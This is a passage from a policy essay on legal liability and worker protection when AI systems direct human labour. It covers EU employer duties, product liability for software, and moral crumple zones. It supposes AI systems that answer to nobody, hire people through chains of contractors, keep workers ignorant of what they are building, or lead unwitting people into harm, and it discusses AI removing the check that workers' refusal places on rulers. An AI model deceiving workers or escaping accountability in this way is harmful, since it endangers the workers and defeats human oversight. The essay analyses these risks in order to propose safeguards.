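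An employer remains responsible for a worker's safety when an AI system directs her work. A 1989 EU law places that duty on employers in every aspect of the work, and hiring outside experts does not remove it, so buying an AI system is unlikely to either. If she were injured in Germany, the country's compulsory accident insurance would pay for her treatment without anyone having to prove fault. The insurer could try to recover the money from the AI's developer. A new EU law on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, so the developer may be liable even if it was not careless. Suing the AI would be pointless because it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

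Proving what went wrong would be harder. The developer might blame the retailer for giving the AI an old plan of the shelves, and the retailer might blame the developer for an instruction that no sensible foreman would give. Both might blame the picker for not looking. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes this last outcome, in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash, even though she had little control over it. Recordings of each instruction would protect the picker if she or her representatives could see them.

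Blaming a newcomer for a bad installation would be especially unfair because the whole arrangement depends on her not second-guessing the AI. A fitter who understands pumps can reasonably share responsibility, but someone who has never seen one cannot judge the instruction, and an employer that hires people on that basis has in effect accepted the responsibility itself. European workers may leave their posts in serious and imminent danger without losing their jobs for it, but they can use this right only if they recognise the danger.

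These rules all assume that some company deployed the AI and can pay. They would not help much if the AI answered to nobody, or if its owner had given it a broad goal and it hired people through a chain of contractors in several countries.

### Workers who see only part of a project

Workers directed by an AI might not know what they were building. An AI that coordinates thousands of people could leave them all as uninformed as the technician on the data-centre site, simply because explanations take time.

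People on large projects have followed narrow instructions and done excellent work without knowing what it was for. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge in Tennessee sat at control panels and kept needles within set limits. Most learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that they had been enriching uranium. In his memoir *The Road to Trinity* (1987), Kenneth Nichols, who oversaw the work for the army, recalled a contest in which the women outproduced a team of scientists, who kept investigating every flicker of the dials.

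AI systems can also lead people to do harm without knowing it. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died. Both said they had thought they were filming a television prank. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one, the other admitted a lesser offence, and both were free by 2019. Criminal law in many countries treats whoever deceives an unwitting helper as the real offender. If an AI had devised the plan and no person had intended it, there might be no real offender to charge, and prosecutors would have to show that the AI's developer or owner had been reckless.

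Existing labour law does little about this problem, because it gives workers a right to know how a system monitors them and makes decisions about them, but not what the project is for. Inspectors who could see the whole plan would be a more direct safeguard. So would a rule that a named engineer must approve the design of anything dangerous, as many countries already require for large buildings.

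Not knowing the purpose of their work would also make workers a weaker check on whoever controls the AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *Liberalism forever* discusses how loyal AI systems could remove that need in armies and bureaucracies. Physical work would be one of the last areas where rulers still needed people, since an AI without enough robots could not build a weapons plant if the builders walked out. But builders who each see one wall or one length of pipe would have no reason to walk out. They could work out what the plant was for only by telling each other what they had seen. The European ban on platforms processing workers' private conversations would help protect those exchanges, though its drafters probably did not have this use in mind.
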